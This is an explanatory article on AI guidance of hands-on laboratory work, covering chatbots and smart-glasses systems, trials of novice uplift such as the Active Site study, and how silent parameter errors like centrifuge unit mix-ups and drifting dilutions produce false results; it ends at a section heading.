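# Human oversight of AI assistants in laboratory work: what can go wrong when an AI guides an experimenter's hands

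## How AI guidance reaches the laboratory bench

In laboratory work, AI guidance means instructions, answers or warnings that a computer program generates and a person acts on by hand. It ranges from a chatbot's reply about how long to heat a sample to smart glasses that display each step as the wearer performs it. The experimenter still opens the tube, sets the dial and presses start. A mistake in the guidance therefore causes damage through the experimenter's actions, and the experimenter has at least a chance to notice it before acting.

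### Laboratories, protocols and parameters

A wet laboratory is a room for handling chemicals, liquids and biological samples, usually at benches full of tubes, racks, bottles and shared machines. In *Wearables in the Wet Lab*, Scholl, Wille and Van Laerhoven describe experiments that last from a few minutes to several days, with pauses while organisms grow. Experimenters often wear gloves and need both hands. To take a note, they have to put down the pipette, a hand-held tool for transferring measured volumes of liquid, and walk to another bench. A paper notebook can also become contaminated. Many experimenters therefore write up their work afterwards, largely from memory.

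At some laboratory benches, a chatbot on a phone is no use during the work itself, however good its answers are. Cleanrooms, for example, keep airborne particles to a very low level. The strictest class permits no particles half a micrometre across or larger, whereas a cubic metre of ordinary city air holds about 35 million. Engineers make microchips, sensors and similar devices in cleanrooms because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit with much smaller features, so access is strict. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on scientific work. One works at a nuclear-fusion laboratory that bars phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean area. Another, a biochemist, follows her steps from a laminated sheet, which she sprays and cleans at the end of the day.

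In both settings, people work from a protocol, the written sequence of steps for an experiment or process. If an institution sets one version for everyone, that version is called a standard operating procedure (SOP). Most steps depend on parameters, which are values such as volume, concentration, time, temperature, speed or power. Even a careful protocol leaves out some of the tacit knowledge of experienced people, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words.

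### What the models do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by generating a reply piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat services built on such models. The model's general knowledge comes from its training, but its information about a particular experiment comes from its context, which is the text, files and images supplied with the question and anything the software looks up.

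A vision-language model takes in images or video as well as text and answers in text. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous et al., 2025) describes how these models are usually built. A vision encoder converts an image or video frame into numbers. Training then aligns those numbers with the language model's representation of words, so that a picture of a pipette becomes associated with the word "pipette" and with what people write about pipettes. This alignment lets the model describe a laboratory scene or compare it with a written step.

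### Three forms of guidance

The simplest form of AI guidance is an answer to a question. Most of the people Hou and colleagues interviewed used AI this way at a computer, before or after the physical work. Six had used it to brainstorm about experimental protocols, and two to verify calculations. Speech lets experimenters ask questions at the bench. ChemistryViews' *Voice-Enabled Lab Assistant* describes an add-on to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that looks up melting points and molecular weights, does simple arithmetic and reads a procedure aloud. Whether the experimenter types or speaks, a question-and-answer system without a camera receives only the information about the bench that the experimenter reports, and it responds only when asked.

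AI can also write the whole protocol, which the experimenter then follows. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe APEX, a system they built for a Harvard cleanroom. Before anyone enters the cleanroom, the user describes the device to be made and revises the plan with the software over several rounds. The software then breaks each phase into standard operating procedures with specific parameters, drawing on expert-curated procedures, notes from earlier runs and local facts such as the measured light output of one exposure machine. A protocol can contain dozens of values, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain only one or two. The experimenter never asked about many of these values individually, and may not reach the steps that use them until hours later.

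The instructions can be video instead of text. *LabInstruct* (2026) uses 204 tasks from five scientific disciplines to test models that generate a video demonstration from a picture of the workspace and a written instruction.

Live guidance adds a camera and runs during the work. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a LabOS headset that shows the next step on the inside of the goggles when the wearer finishes the previous one, and flashes a warning when a hand moves towards the wrong tube. Cong and colleagues explain that the glasses send video to a server in segments of about five to ten seconds. A vision-language model checks the footage against the protocol at four frames per second, and the server returns a message that the glasses turn into text or sound. The analysis can't begin until the segment ends, so a warning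 about a quick movement, such as emptying a pipette, may well come after the liquid has gone in.

Some live systems only narrate or demonstrate the next step, while others try to correct the user. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of models that interpret first-person footage, treats this difference between passive guidance and active coaching as important. It also describes current models as brittle at detecting mistakes as they happen, the ability coaching most needs.

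### One task, from question to result

Spinning down a sample is routine laboratory work. A centrifuge spins tubes around a central axis, and denser material moves to the bottom of each tube. Suppose an experimenter has cultured human cells suspended in liquid and wants to collect them as a pellet, a small packed mass, and pour away the liquid.

The experimenter asks an AI assistant how fast to spin the cells. This question can already lead to an error, because "cells" might mean bacteria, which usually need a much greater force than human cells do. The model can resolve this ambiguity only if its context includes the cell type. It may also need details of the tube, the volume and the rotor (the part of the machine that holds the tubes). Without the rotor's size, the model can still recommend a force, but it can only guess at the speed. An attached protocol for a different cell type may also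 mislead the model by supplying a value that doesn't apply.

Now suppose the instruction comes back as 300 × g for five minutes, a common setting for human cells. The "× g" expresses force as a multiple of the Earth's gravity. Many centrifuges also accept a speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), and the conversion depends on the rotor:

force (× g) = 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × N²

Here r is the distance from the axis in centimetres and N is the speed in rpm. At a radius of 10 centimetres, 300 × g requires about 1,640 rpm. The instruction could have the wrong number or unit, or leave out a necessary step, such as placing a tube of equal weight opposite the sample to balance the rotor.

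An experimenter can misread a correct instruction, or mishear it if the reply is spoken. If the reply gives 300 × g and the experimenter enters 300 on a display set to rpm, the force at that radius is about 10 × g, one-thirtieth of what the cells need, because force rises with the square of speed.

An experimenter who has understood every number correctly may still load the wrong tube or stop the run early. Connected equipment can reduce such errors. *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* describes a set-up in which smart glasses show the remaining run time during centrifugation. The experimenter also uses the glasses to scan codes on the materials, and the software checks for the right chemical and the expiry date.

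The last link is the result and how the experimenter interprets it. At 10 × g for five minutes, most of the cells stay suspended, and the experimenter pours them away with the liquid. The small pellet that remains looks much like the harvest from a culture that grew badly. If the experimenter then asks the assistant why the cells are growing badly, its next advice starts from a false premise. Live guidance keeps all of these links and adds a step in which the model interprets what the camera recorded.

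### Two directions of supervision

During live guidance, the AI compares the experimenter's actions with the protocol. The experimenter, in turn, is supposed to judge whether the AI's instructions and warnings make sense.

An AI that checks an experimenter's work can catch mistakes that a tired colleague might not look for. People add reagents at the wrong temperature and skip steps when they are short of time. Lin and colleagues point out that experienced cleanroom users confuse parameters when they run several batches at once. In one of their examples, a step required 50 watts for 30 seconds, the user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, and the software raised an alert.

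But an alert of this kind depends on the protocol being correct. If the protocol contains the wrong value, a system that compares actions with it will accept the wrong setting and warn about the right one. This matters most where AI wrote the protocol, since the monitoring checks only whether the person followed it, not whether it is correct.

The experimenter has to catch that sort of mistake, and in some respects this is harder than the software's job. The software can make the same comparison all day, while the experimenter has to judge the advice from training and experience, often with both hands occupied. A beginner may have little training or experience to draw on. The wording of the advice gives few clues to whether it is right. A nuclear-fusion scientist told Hou and colleagues that ChatGPT will "confidently tell you things that are actually wrong". A neuroscientist in the same study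 weighed the time AI might save against the hours of surgery and months of animal training that one bad answer could waste. People with that much to lose have a strong reason to check the advice, but they may not have the means.

### Where robots do the work instead

In a robotic laboratory, machines carry out the steps instead of people. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and measure the products overnight, and each result informs the next experiment. When a rack jams, the system stops and alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix it. In such a laboratory, a wrong parameter can pass from software to machine without anyone at the bench reading it.

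People still work in these laboratories. Google has a research prototype in which AI designs molecules and runs tests on a liquid-handling robot. Before each command, its software checks for problems such as a collision, a pipette drawing air or a mismatched container. Researchers still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the project. Robots also remain poorly suited to much bench work. *LabInstruct* attributes this to fine manipulation, long procedures and variation between laboratories, and Lin and colleagues give similar reasons for keeping human hands in the cleanroom. The two arrangements can overlap, as in LabOS, which includes an experimental robotic arm that takes over repetitive jobs such as mixing.

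### From Google Glass to AI safety glasses

Researchers were trying to put instructions at the bench before today's AI models existed. Scholl and colleagues list several earlier systems, including LabScape, which showed procedures as interactive flowcharts, and eLabBench, which replaced the bench top with a digital display. In their own 2015 study, 22 people with no experience of biology experiments wore Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses, while extracting DNA from an onion and a tomato. All of them finished the 18 steps, taking between 18 and 45 minutes. But the text was fixed, and the wearer moved through it by voice or touch. The researchers analysed data from a wrist-worn motion sensor only afterwards, so nothing warned a participant who cut a ten-minute water bath short. Voice assistants came next. The University of Southampton's *Alexa the scientist* (2018) reports that staff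 recorded and recalled laboratory information through Amazon Echo speakers. Nature Careers' *Alexa, do science! Voice-activated assistants hit the lab* describes a doctoral student in Göttingen who had to measure cells in the dark, often wrote nothing down, and in 2019 volunteered to try a voice note-taking system.

In 2025, vision-language models became able to interpret the camera's view during the experiment. The papers on LabOS and APEX appeared that October and November. Commercial hardware is following, though little of it has reached ordinary laboratories. In June 2026 VITURE (2026), which makes display glasses, announced camera-equipped safety glasses that coach the wearer through SOPs. Prices start at $600, and shipping is expected in early 2027. By the end of November the company was working with BIOVIA, a life-science software brand, on a version that answers spoken questions about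 experimental steps and records the work. That laboratory use was still at the pilot stage, according to 界面新闻's *达索系统与VITURE合作，AI眼镜试点用于实验室数据记录* (2026).

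## What guidance does for a beginner's results

AI guidance has the most to offer people who are new to a laboratory, because they make the most mistakes and experienced colleagues rarely have time to watch them work. A chatbot or headset that answered questions and caught slips could save samples and shorten training. Researchers have tested this at the bench, with mixed results. In the largest trial, chatbots helped beginners modestly with some skills but did not detectably help them finish a long sequence of tasks. Developers of more specialised systems, however, report that beginners matched experts in a single session.

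### Tacit knowledge and competence

People learn tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols leave out, mostly by watching and doing. In cell culture, it includes keeping microbes out of the sample and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. In a cleanroom, according to Lin and colleagues, it includes a sense of timing, careful handling and judgement suited to the circumstances. A video can convey some of this better than text, but the viewer still has to practise.

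A beginner can finish a task under guidance without becoming competent at it. A competent experimenter can repeat the task without the guide, notice when something looks wrong and recover. Someone who has followed forty prompts in the right order may not be able to do any of these. A finished task is enough if the laboratory only needs one coated wafer today, but if it relies on the experimenter to catch the AI's mistakes, the experimenter must be competent, and guidance that replaces practice could make competence harder to acquire.

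Most evidence so far concerns finished tasks. In the largest trial, participants who had chatbots kept them until the end, so nobody knows how well those participants would have worked without the chatbots.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial in the summer of 2025. For biosecurity reasons, the researchers wanted to know whether chatbots would help an untrained person learn the laboratory skills involved in making a virus. The trial is also the best available evidence on how much a chatbot helps any beginner with laboratory work.

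For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of chatbot training. Both groups then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

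The five tasks were accurate pipetting, keeping human cells growing, assembling DNA, producing a harmless laboratory virus and measuring RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production made up the core sequence. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task, leaving them to find a procedure, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Participants could try as often as they liked. The chatbots were leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with their safety filters switched off, which makes refusals a less likely explanation for a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

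Four people with chatbots completed the core sequence, against five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, also gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
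| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and the result is largely inconclusive. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were only nine successes in total. They calculate that they therefore had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

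Most forecasters had expected better results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the chatbot group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They overestimated both groups, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without AI.

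Cell culture provides the best evidence that chatbots helped. If they had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with chatbots and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This "per-protocol" result is below the 5% threshold, but it deserves less weight than the comparison of everyone, because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave. The researchers also tested several tasks without tightening the threshold, which made a chance finding more likely. The benefit is still probably real, because about the same number of people dropped out of each group and the chatbot group did better on speed, attempts and completion.

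The researchers then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The chatbot group was ahead at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 leads are not separate pieces of evidence, because people must complete a task's earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to carry forward. But they do suggest that chatbots help people get started. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

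### Where the chatbots' help ran out

The chatbots did worst at DNA assembly, and the first part of that task requires no manual skill. Participants had to compare DNA sequences on a screen and decide which components to combine. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong reagents. Participants with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

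The advice was worse than the trial's original figures implied. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials for this task as having asked for the right components. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many of those 56 had asked for several components, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method.

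Only 29 people therefore had any chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did, about twice the rate the original count suggests. The 29 may have been more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. But their result weakens a popular reading of the trial, that chatbots failed because text can't teach manual skill. On this task, about half of the people who requested materials had failed before manual skill mattered.

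Neither heavier chatbot use nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes for such an analysis. However, people who are stuck probably ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from using the chatbots. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Four in ten never uploaded an image, so they never got a chatbot's opinion on how their cells looked.

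Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach skills such as sterile handling better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had chatbots came to think them less helpful, while those without grew more confident that a chatbot would have helped them.

Tests on a screen have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners without them. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did longer tasks that involved programming. A beginner can give the model a well-written exam question word for word, but at the bench they have to notice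 a problem and describe it before the model can help, and they may not know enough to recognise a bad answer.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results, although the researchers warn against reading much into them. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a text model, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, participants had to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed all the steps at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

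The groups differed less clearly in their final samples. After second attempts, a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, detected the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still produce a split at least this favourable to ChatGPT half the time. Experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the study doesn't show how far people would have got without that help. One person in each group passed every check on the final run but still had no detectable protein. The checks, which mostly tested whether the bacteria had grown, didn't detect whatever went wrong.

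While designing the study, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that took in video and speech as well as text, because they expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions. ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers also found its voice annoying and its questions too frequent, and they struggled to position the camera. Most ended up relying on the text. The researchers then switched to o1, which seemed to solve the equipment problem, although its long answers slowed people down.

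The red-button instruction is a small example of a general model guessing when it lacks local information. The guess was reasonable, since many machines have a red button, but it was useless for the device on the bench. An experienced user would ignore it, but a beginner who can't find the button may conclude that they have the wrong machine or are looking in the wrong place. The researchers saw such instructions cause substantial confusion.

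### Favourable reports from specialised systems

The most striking results come from APEX, the Harvard cleanroom system, which guides users through a headset. Lin and colleagues compared beginners using APEX, beginners with only the operating manuals, and experienced users on three standard jobs. One was etching, which removes material from a wafer, the thin disc on which devices are made. Beginners with only the manual often hesitated, took steps in the wrong order or failed to finish, while those using APEX completed the sequence about as quickly as experienced users, within a single session.

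The second job was spin-coating, in which a machine spins the wafer to spread a liquid into a thin, even film. The APEX users produced a film within the target thickness range on the first attempt. Those with manuals either failed to make a continuous film or made one far outside that range. In photolithography, which uses light to print a pattern, the APEX users made patterns comparable to the experts', while those with manuals gave up partway or produced distorted ones.

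The differences are large, and film thickness is an objective measure, taken by an instrument at three places on each wafer. But the main text doesn't give the number of participants, and the graphs appear to show only about two per group. Members of the team ran the experiments and analysed the videos themselves, and nothing suggests they did so without knowing who had used APEX. The senior author is also a cofounder of a company called AIScientists. The results may still be correct, but with groups this small, one quick learner could account for much of the gap.

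Reports on LabOS, a similar headset system for biology laboratories, have also been favourable. A Scientific American article describes trainees who performed like experts after one week. People improve a good deal in a week of practice whatever help they have, so the useful comparison is with trainees who spend the same week with an ordinary instructor.

CRISPR-GPT uses language models, without a camera, to plan experiments in gene editing, the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that junior researchers new to gene editing used it to switch off four genes in lung cancer cells and activate two in melanoma cells, succeeding at the first attempt. Measurements of the edits, the resulting proteins and the behaviour of the cells provide good evidence that the experiments worked. There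 is much weaker evidence that CRISPR-GPT was the reason, because these were demonstrations, with no comparison group of similar researchers working from published protocols. The users also had scientific experience, and probably brought some of the bench skills that the Active Site participants lacked.

### Live guidance or easier tests?

One explanation for the gap between APEX and the chatbots is that live guidance works better. Beginners often don't know there is anything to ask, and a headset, unlike a chatbot, guides them without being asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on the user's view, might serve beginners better than text. The popularity of YouTube in their trial is consistent with this.

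The tests also differed in other ways, each of which favoured APEX. Its users received procedures that experts had prepared for that cleanroom, aligned with recordings of experts doing each step. The Active Site participants had only a goal, and much of their difficulty came from having to find a correct procedure and the right materials, which APEX users did not have to do. A beginner might have done nearly as well with the same procedures and recordings on a tablet.

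The alternatives differed too. The APEX study compared its system with a manual, while the Active Site study compared chatbots with the whole internet, including the videos that participants rated most highly. Lin and colleagues also compared APEX with general-purpose models on spin-coating, and APEX scored 30% higher for the completeness of its guidance and 34% higher for accuracy. But in that test an expert rated the models' messages about recorded images, and no group of beginners made films with a chatbot's help.

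The Los Alamos volunteers, by contrast, had a model that could see and speak but had no prepared information about the equipment, and they went back to reading text. CRISPR-GPT had expert guidelines but no view of the bench, and its users succeeded. Two small cases can't establish the cause, but they suggest that accurate local information matters at least as much as a camera.

A fair test would separate the effect of live guidance from the effect of the material itself. Researchers could give every beginner the same correct procedure and expert recordings, with half assigned at random to see them on a tablet and half to receive them through live guidance. People who didn't know the assignments would judge the products. A third group, taught by an experienced human instructor, would show how much of the usual training the headset could replace. Until someone runs such a trial, it is reasonable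 to believe that APEX helps a beginner more than a manual does, but the evidence falls well short of showing that live guidance brings beginners in general to an expert's level.

### Newer models

All the chatbots in the Active Site trial are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts. The 2025 models also did much worse on poorly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore probably show a larger benefit for DNA assembly, where wrong advice did a lot of damage. The benefit might change less for pipetting, where four in five people succeeded anyway.

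No comparable bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Most newer studies test the models on their own. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Better interpretation should make a model more useful for explaining a failed experiment, but the test doesn't involve beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but benefit from it less in the laboratory than at the desk.

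Trials with people are slow compared with how often new models are released. One of the Active Site authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether scores on computer-based tests still predict what people can do. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expect slow progress. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. There is little reason to trust these predictions, given how far off the forecasters' first ones were and what the transcripts have since revealed about the models' mistakes.

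### Errors with guidance and without it

Beginners often fail without AI too, so AI guidance can't be judged only by its mistakes, such as the wrong reagents or the red button. In the Active Site trial, 45% of the internet group never completed the cell-culture task in eight weeks, and 22% never met the standard for pipetting. So few people passed the pipetting test at first that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard to let them move on. Experienced cleanroom users also make mistakes, such as confusing parameters between batches.

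A fair comparison therefore measures error rates with and without guidance, for the same people and the same task. In the Active Site trial, 31% of participants failed at cell culture with chatbots and 45% failed without them. For DNA assembly, the failure rates were 84% with chatbots and 82% without. A list of the chatbots' wrong answers would not reveal either result. Nor would a list of the errors that a headset had caught, because it leaves out the correct actions that the headset led people to abandon.

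Some simple arithmetic shows why the answer depends on the user. Let e be the share of steps that an experimenter gets wrong without help. Suppose guidance prevents a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share s of the steps that the experimenter would have got right. The error rate with guidance is then:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

If a beginner gets 20% of steps wrong, guidance that prevents half of those errors but spoils 3% of the correct steps lowers the error rate to 12.4%. For an expert who gets only 2% of steps wrong, the same guidance raises the rate to 3.9%, because there are few errors to prevent and many correct steps to spoil. In practice an expert would reject more of the bad advice, so the guidance would spoil fewer correct steps. But a laboratory still can't assume that a system which helped its trainees will help its senior staff.

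The error rate also counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. Guidance that prevents ten spilled samples but causes one burn lowers the error rate, yet it may do more harm than good. A laboratory comparing the two rates should count injuries, damaged equipment and false results separately from wasted materials.

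## Silent parameter errors: wrong values that look right

A silent parameter error is a wrong value that looks plausible and causes no visible problem when the experimenter uses it. It can produce a false result, which a laboratory may not notice as it would an injury or a broken machine. The centrifuge starts, the liquid stays clear and the timer runs as usual. The first sign of trouble may come days later, when the experiment ends.

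Other mistakes are obvious at once. An experimenter who reads "draw up 2 millilitres" while holding a pipette with a capacity of 200 microlitres notices the problem before touching the sample. The red button that ChatGPT invented at Los Alamos confused people, but they could not press it because it did not exist. Some errors are silent only on certain equipment. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs written protocols and divides the work between people and machines. One centrifuge on its list of 45 devices accepts forces from 100 to 2,000 × g. An instruction to spin at 5,000 × g would stop the work on that machine, but a more powerful centrifuge would carry it out.

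A deliberate change to a protocol can look the same on paper as an error. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into bacteria. One was to spin down the bacteria and remove half the liquid before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid treating these fragile cells that way, so a reviewer could easily have taken the step for a mistake, but it raised the yield more than thirtyfold. The scientists knew they were departing from the standard method and ran the two versions side by side. If a chatbot puts the same step into a protocol that the experimenter believes is standard, the experimenter won't know there are two versions to compare.

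### Where the wrong values come from

Most silent parameter errors have one of six origins. An omitted step is included because it amounts to a value of zero. Leaving out a ten-minute wait has the same effect as writing "wait 0 minutes", but a written zero is easier to notice.

| Origin | Example | Why nothing looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The model has no reliable incubation time for an enzyme and writes "20 minutes" | Twenty minutes is an ordinary time |
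| Wrong unit | The protocol has 3,000 × g, but the instruction has 3,000 rpm | The centrifuge runs normally |
| Stock confused with working concentration | The recipe assumes a diluted buffer, but the bottle holds a tenfold concentrate | Both are clear liquids |
| Value right for another instrument or reagent version | The recipe uses 10 microlitres of a double-strength mix, but the new bottle is five times working strength | The product and volume look familiar |
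| Omitted step | The protocol has no step to stop a labelling reaction before washing the cells | The remaining steps read smoothly |
| Value misheard or misread | The assistant says "fifteen microlitres" and the experimenter hears "fifty" | The pipette can deliver either volume |

The origin of a wrong value determines which check will work. Looking up an invented value in a good source will usually expose it. If the value is right for another instrument, though, the same check can make the experimenter more confident in it, because the number appears in a published protocol. Improving the model's knowledge won't prevent an experimenter from mishearing a correct number, but comparing the machine's settings with the protocol can catch that kind of mistake, as APEX did with the wrong etching setting.

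Wrong materials can be as hard to see as wrong numbers, because one tube of clear liquid looks much like another. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that chatbots often suggested incorrect reagents.

*BioPlanner* (2023) had a laboratory scientist check, line by line, protocols that a language model had rewritten as program-like steps. 59% needed no edits, and 17% needed changes to more than three lines. The most common error was a number without a unit, which in most cases would not have stopped a competent scientist. Missing details of technique and materials without a stated composition were more serious. The models are long out of date, but the finding about units still matters for beginners. An expert knows that "incubate at 37" means degrees Celsius, but a beginner who sees "add 5" has to ask or guess the unit, and the guess may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

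### A centrifuge set in the wrong unit

Suppose a protocol for collecting bacteria specifies 3,000 × g for ten minutes, and the AI's summary of it says 3,000 rpm. At a radius of 10 centimetres, the formula that converts speed to force gives:

1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × 10 × 3,000² ≈ 1,006 × g

Reaching 3,000 × g would take about 5,180 rpm, so the bacteria experience a third of the intended force. Particles settle at a speed roughly proportional to the force, so ten minutes at this setting moves the bacteria about as far as little more than three minutes at the right one. A pellet still forms, but some of the bacteria stay in the liquid and the experimenter pours them away.

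The machine may even accept the wrong setting and reject the right one. The centrifuge on Li and colleagues' list takes either a speed of 100 to 4,200 rpm or a force of 100 to 2,000 × g. If the correct setting were 3,000 × g, the centrifuge would reject it but accept 3,000 rpm. A range check on the speed alone would also miss the error.

The harm from entering a force as though it were a speed depends on the number. At a radius of 10 centimetres, the mistake multiplies the intended force by the number divided by about 8,900, which is why the earlier mix-up at 300 × g was so damaging. At 9,000 × g, the same mistake happens to give almost exactly the right force, and at 12,000 × g it gives a third too much. A laboratory could therefore make this mistake on fast spins for years without noticing, then lose a sample on a gentle one.

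A speed in rpm that is correct for one rotor can also be wrong for another. On a rotor with a radius of 18 centimetres, 3,000 rpm gives about 1,810 × g. An experimenter who copies the setting to the 10-centimetre rotor gets 44% less force, although every number and unit matches the original.

### A dilution that drifts

To make a tenfold dilution, the experimenter adds one part sample to nine parts liquid, for ten parts in total. But some people read "1:10" as one part sample plus ten parts liquid, which makes eleven. The concentration is then 10/11 of the intended one, or about 9% too low. Many biological measurements vary by more than that from one run to the next, so the experimenter is unlikely to notice the error from a single dilution.

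Experimenters often repeat the dilution, each time starting from the previous tube, to get from billions of cells to a number they can count. The errors then multiply. After six steps, the concentration is (10/11)⁶, or about 56%, of the labeled value. The experimenter believes the sample is diluted a million times, but it is diluted about 1.77 million times.

Whether this mistake makes results too low or too high depends on what the tubes are for. Someone counting bacteria might find 56 colonies instead of 100, multiply by a million and report too few. Someone else might use the same series as standards, which are samples of known concentration that unknown samples are compared with. Each standard is then weaker than its label, so an unknown sample that matches the sixth tube appears 77% more concentrated than it is.

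A routine quality check may not catch a wrong dilution. Quantitative PCR measures DNA by copying it in repeated cycles and recording how many cycles it takes to reach a set signal. If the DNA doubles in every cycle, an elevenfold dilution delays the signal by log₂ 11, or about 3.46 cycles. An experimenter who thinks the dilution was tenfold calculates the copying efficiency as 10^(1/3.46) − 1, or about 95%, which is within the 90% to 110% range that laboratories commonly accept. The points on the graph also fall on a straight line, because each dilution step contains the same error, and a straight line is normally a sign of careful pipetting.

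### Why the failure appears late

In both examples the damage happens within minutes, but the experimenter sees no sign of it until the results come in. By then, many other things could explain a disappointing result. The hypothesis may have been wrong, an enzyme may have spoiled in the freezer, or the experimenter may have handled the cells roughly.

Another of GPT-5's proposals was to add two proteins to the DNA-joining reaction, which together raised its efficiency 2.6-fold. When the scientists added either protein alone, the reaction did worse than the standard method. If an AI assistant wrote out the improved protocol for another laboratory and left out one of the proteins, an experimenter who followed it exactly would get fewer colonies than before. The experimenter would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the new method doesn't work, because a correct test of a bad method would give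 the same result.

Experimenters who doubt a result usually repeat the experiment, but this doesn't expose a wrong value in the protocol, because the second run uses the same value and fails in the same way. Consistent results are normally evidence that an effect is real, so repetition can make experimenters more confident in a false conclusion. Using an independently written protocol would be more informative, though few people would think to do so unless they already suspected the original one.

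A single run isn't reliable either. In its initial screen of GPT-5's proposals, the laboratory measured each of 44 reactions once. OpenAI reports that when the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. Ordinary variation of this size can hide a wrong value as well as look like an improvement. An experimenter may get one good result despite the error, decide that the protocol works and spend weeks trying to repeat it.

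Sometimes the experimenter fixes the symptom instead of the cause. If the pellet is always small because the centrifuge speed is wrong, growing twice as much culture solves the immediate problem. But the wrong speed stays in the laboratory's protocol, along with a second adjustment that makes sense only because of it. A newcomer who later corrects the speed will seem to have broken a working method.

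### What controls can and cannot reveal

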